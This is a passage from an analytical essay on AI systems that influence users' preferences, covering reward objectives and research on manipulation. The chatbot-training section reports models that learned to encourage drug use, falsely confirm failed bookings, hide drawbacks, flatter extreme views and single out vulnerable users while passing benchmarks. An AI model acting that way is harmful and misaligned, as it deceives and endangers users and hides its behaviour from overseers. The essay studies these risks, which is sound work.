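Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward compare Bob with the person he would have been without the system. Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in because it lets his evaluation develop. But it doesn't protect Derek. He would still want to be a poet without the system, so the objective still favours pushing him into a life he will hate. The constrained version prevents this by requiring every possible sequence of evaluative states to be exactly as likely as it would be without the system. That requirement also rules out a tutoring program that gives its pupils a love of French.

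A privileged reward could be what Bob would want if he were fully informed, provided there is a single answer, or it could be his choices with the known biases removed. If the designer chooses well, the objective has no other flaw. But choosing well is most of the problem. For example, a designer who privileged Derek's ambition would make Derek miserable.

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if every reachable evaluation rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved by any evaluation without becoming worse by another. If the system could also show Bob a bicycle repair video that both evaluations rate at 5, it would do so under ParetoUD. It would never show him a conspiracy video, because his natural evaluation rates that below doing nothing.

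Of the eight objectives, only ParetoUD rules out every system that is worse than no system by any of the person's reachable evaluations. These include evaluations that only manipulation could produce. A fitness app that encouraged exercise could therefore fail the test if a system could turn its user against exercise, even though nobody had done so.

### Why a larger state doesn't help

One could try to remove the ambiguity as Stigler and Becker did with changing tastes, by treating θ as part of the state and using a single reward function R(s, θ, a). The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process with a well-defined best policy.

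But someone still has to choose the reward for showing Bob a conspiracy video once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If it is 100, because he now likes the video, the result is real-time reward, and the system converts him. If it is −100, because he objected at the start, the result is initial reward. The larger state allows either value but provides no basis for choosing between them.

Bob's behaviour can't show whether he is better off as a conspiracy theorist, just as the office worker's choices couldn't show whether she was better off as a coffee lover. If we subtract 200 from every value in the conspiracy theorist's evaluation, he makes the same choices. But ten videos from the natural state now total −1,000, so a system that maximises real-time reward doesn't change his preferences.

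Carroll and colleagues add that the right answer may depend on facts the mathematics leaves out. Influence can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose the action is a piano lesson, worth −100 to a child who hates practising and 100 to the keen pianist she becomes. Many parents would pay for the lessons. The two situations have the same states, actions and rewards, so no formula that uses only these can treat them differently.

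All of this assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes θ. In practice, the designer would have to infer both from behaviour, which brings all the difficulties of inferring a fixed reward function.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

The theory shows when influence would pay, but a real training process might not find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising. There were four kinds of conversation:

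- In therapy conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to report success, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
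- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all of the simulated conversations involve changing what users want. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the political users already held their views, so the chatbot only had to agree. A false booking confirmation changes a user's belief. The advice conversations come closest to constructing a preference, because the users had not decided and the chatbot's account of the options swayed them. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulation to reward this. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. The result shows that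 training can lead a chatbot to exploit such an incentive, but not how often real users would create one.

The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Short background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to behave properly with everyone else. The result held when the descriptions of the vulnerable users didn't mention gullibility. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

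Standard tests often missed the harmful behavior too. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language barely changed in many cases, and didn't change at all when 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, it stopped the false confirmations but left the chatbot steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

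No real people took part in the simulations. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions, but that evidence concerns beliefs rather than preferences. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about the slow changes that, in theory, long horizons should encourage.

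### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A chatbot may flatter people without having learned that flattery changes them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and other models that stand in for human judges on pairs of answers, varying features such as flattery, padding and vagueness one at a time. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A chatbot trained on such a model would become more flattering because the model overrates flattery, even if no user's preferences changed. Flattery in a deployed system is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned to influence anyone.

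Developers may also change people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to state preferences that fit the formula used to learn from them. One formula assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward collected in each, while another assumes that they compare how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. If people can learn to answer by the assumed formula, the inferred reward function should be more accurate. But this assumes that people already have an underlying reward function. If someone has not yet formed a preference, learning how to compare the clips could help create it.

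Preference change is a greater concern in personalised systems because they learn what persuades each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's preferences towards commercially or politically useful ones and then appears to serve those preferences. The paper doesn't measure this risk. The chatbot that singled out 2% of its users shows part of the mechanism, because its behaviour depended on what it could infer about each user.

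### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and ask which changes to allow. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. Their model tracks these layers together with the person's beliefs. It also separates what the system does from how designers have it present information and ask questions. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

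- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, such as a job taken to support a family that leaves no time for them.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person regrets the whole course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind her preferences don't grow.
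- Empowerment favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

Bob's case shows why one constraint isn't enough. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist who is glad he saw the videos. Epistemic integrity would, because the videos give him false beliefs. But it wouldn't help someone whose feed gave her a taste for ever shorter videos, because a taste needn't rest on a factual error. Bounded influence is the constraint that matters for her.

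That constraint compares the average evaluative state at each step with the average under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(t) = distance between (average θ at step t with the system) and (average θ at step t under the baseline)

Δ(t) must not exceed one limit at any step, and its sum over all steps must not exceed another. Suppose Bob's natural state is 0, the conspiracy theorist's is 1, and the limit per step is 0.1. A system that showed the videos every time would exceed that limit, but one that converted Bob with a probability of 10% would pass. So would one that was equally likely to make someone far more left-wing or far more right-wing, because the two changes cancel out in the average. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence doesn't have this problem, since it compares the probabilities of different sequences instead of averages.

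The limit on the sum also has the odd effect of counting a constant difference again at every step. If an AI tutor keeps a pupil's interest in reading 0.1 above the baseline, a total allowance of 5 runs out after 50 steps, even though the difference hasn't grown since the first. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education could be a human tutor, which would help if a human tutor had the same effect. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may do harm.

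In this scheme, whoever chooses the baseline, the distance measure and the limits sets the standard. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and say they involve value judgments. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, and their own constraints allow more action, but only because someone has decided how much influence is acceptable. Someone also has to choose the target. Kanwal and Tran define it as the person's true well-being, which nobody can observe directly, so the system has to work from an estimate.

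A developer could solve part of the measurement problem by giving a new assistant to a random half of a group, making the others wait six months, and then comparing what the two halves want. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those who quit followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Asking people about their preferences may partly construct them, but both halves would face the same questions, so a difference between them would still suggest that the assistant had influenced its users. The comparison would reveal average effects more easily than effects on a small group like the vulnerable 2%. It would show how far preferences had changed, but not whether the change was acceptable.

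### Holding the system to the standards of its role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think a reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. But they argue that an assistant that helps someone over many years can't take her preferences as its target, because she will change and some of those changes won't make her better informed. They propose that the assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a good doctor or teacher.

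On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants or that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending that one is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating her, and it takes other people's interests into account. So Derek's assistant might tell him what poets' lives are usually like and help him try writing at weekends. It wouldn't need to decide whether to trust the ambitious Derek's judgment or the disappointed Derek's.

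Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually say which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would personally enjoy, so their picks are evidence about a shared standard. It then matters less whether each annotator had a stable preference, although annotators who understand "helpful" differently would still be describing different standards.

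Under the proposal, an assistant may let values grow but may not manipulate them, so it still has to distinguish good influence from bad, which was the question about Bob and the piano lessons. Even a neutral explanation presents the facts in some order, and the order could decide the choice of someone with gaps in her ranking. The proposal adds the point that people can often agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on how its user should turn out. For example, a rule against false booking confirmations doesn't depend on anyone's future preferences.

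Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, with different standards for different systems. In practice, developers often leave these standards vague. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also warn that replacing human judges with language models could leave people fewer ways to contest the values the systems end up with.

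Standards for the system's behaviour are easier to check than limits on preference change, because a judge can read a conversation without knowing what the user would otherwise have wanted. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) offer categories that could serve as a checklist, including outputs that distort what users believe, keep them talking longer than they intended, or steer them towards particular decisions. But the language models that judged Williams and colleagues' chatbot often missed subtle steering, although they detected open encouragement of harm. Judges would also need to read conversations with the users most at risk, since a random sample would contain few such conversations.

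The systems could also change the standards people use to judge them. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society. If assistants always praise their users, and people come to see constant praise as part of good assistance as a result, a chatbot that flatters everyone will meet their standards. Developers could look for this by asking new and long-standing users to judge the same conversations, ideally after randomly choosing who gets the assistant first.
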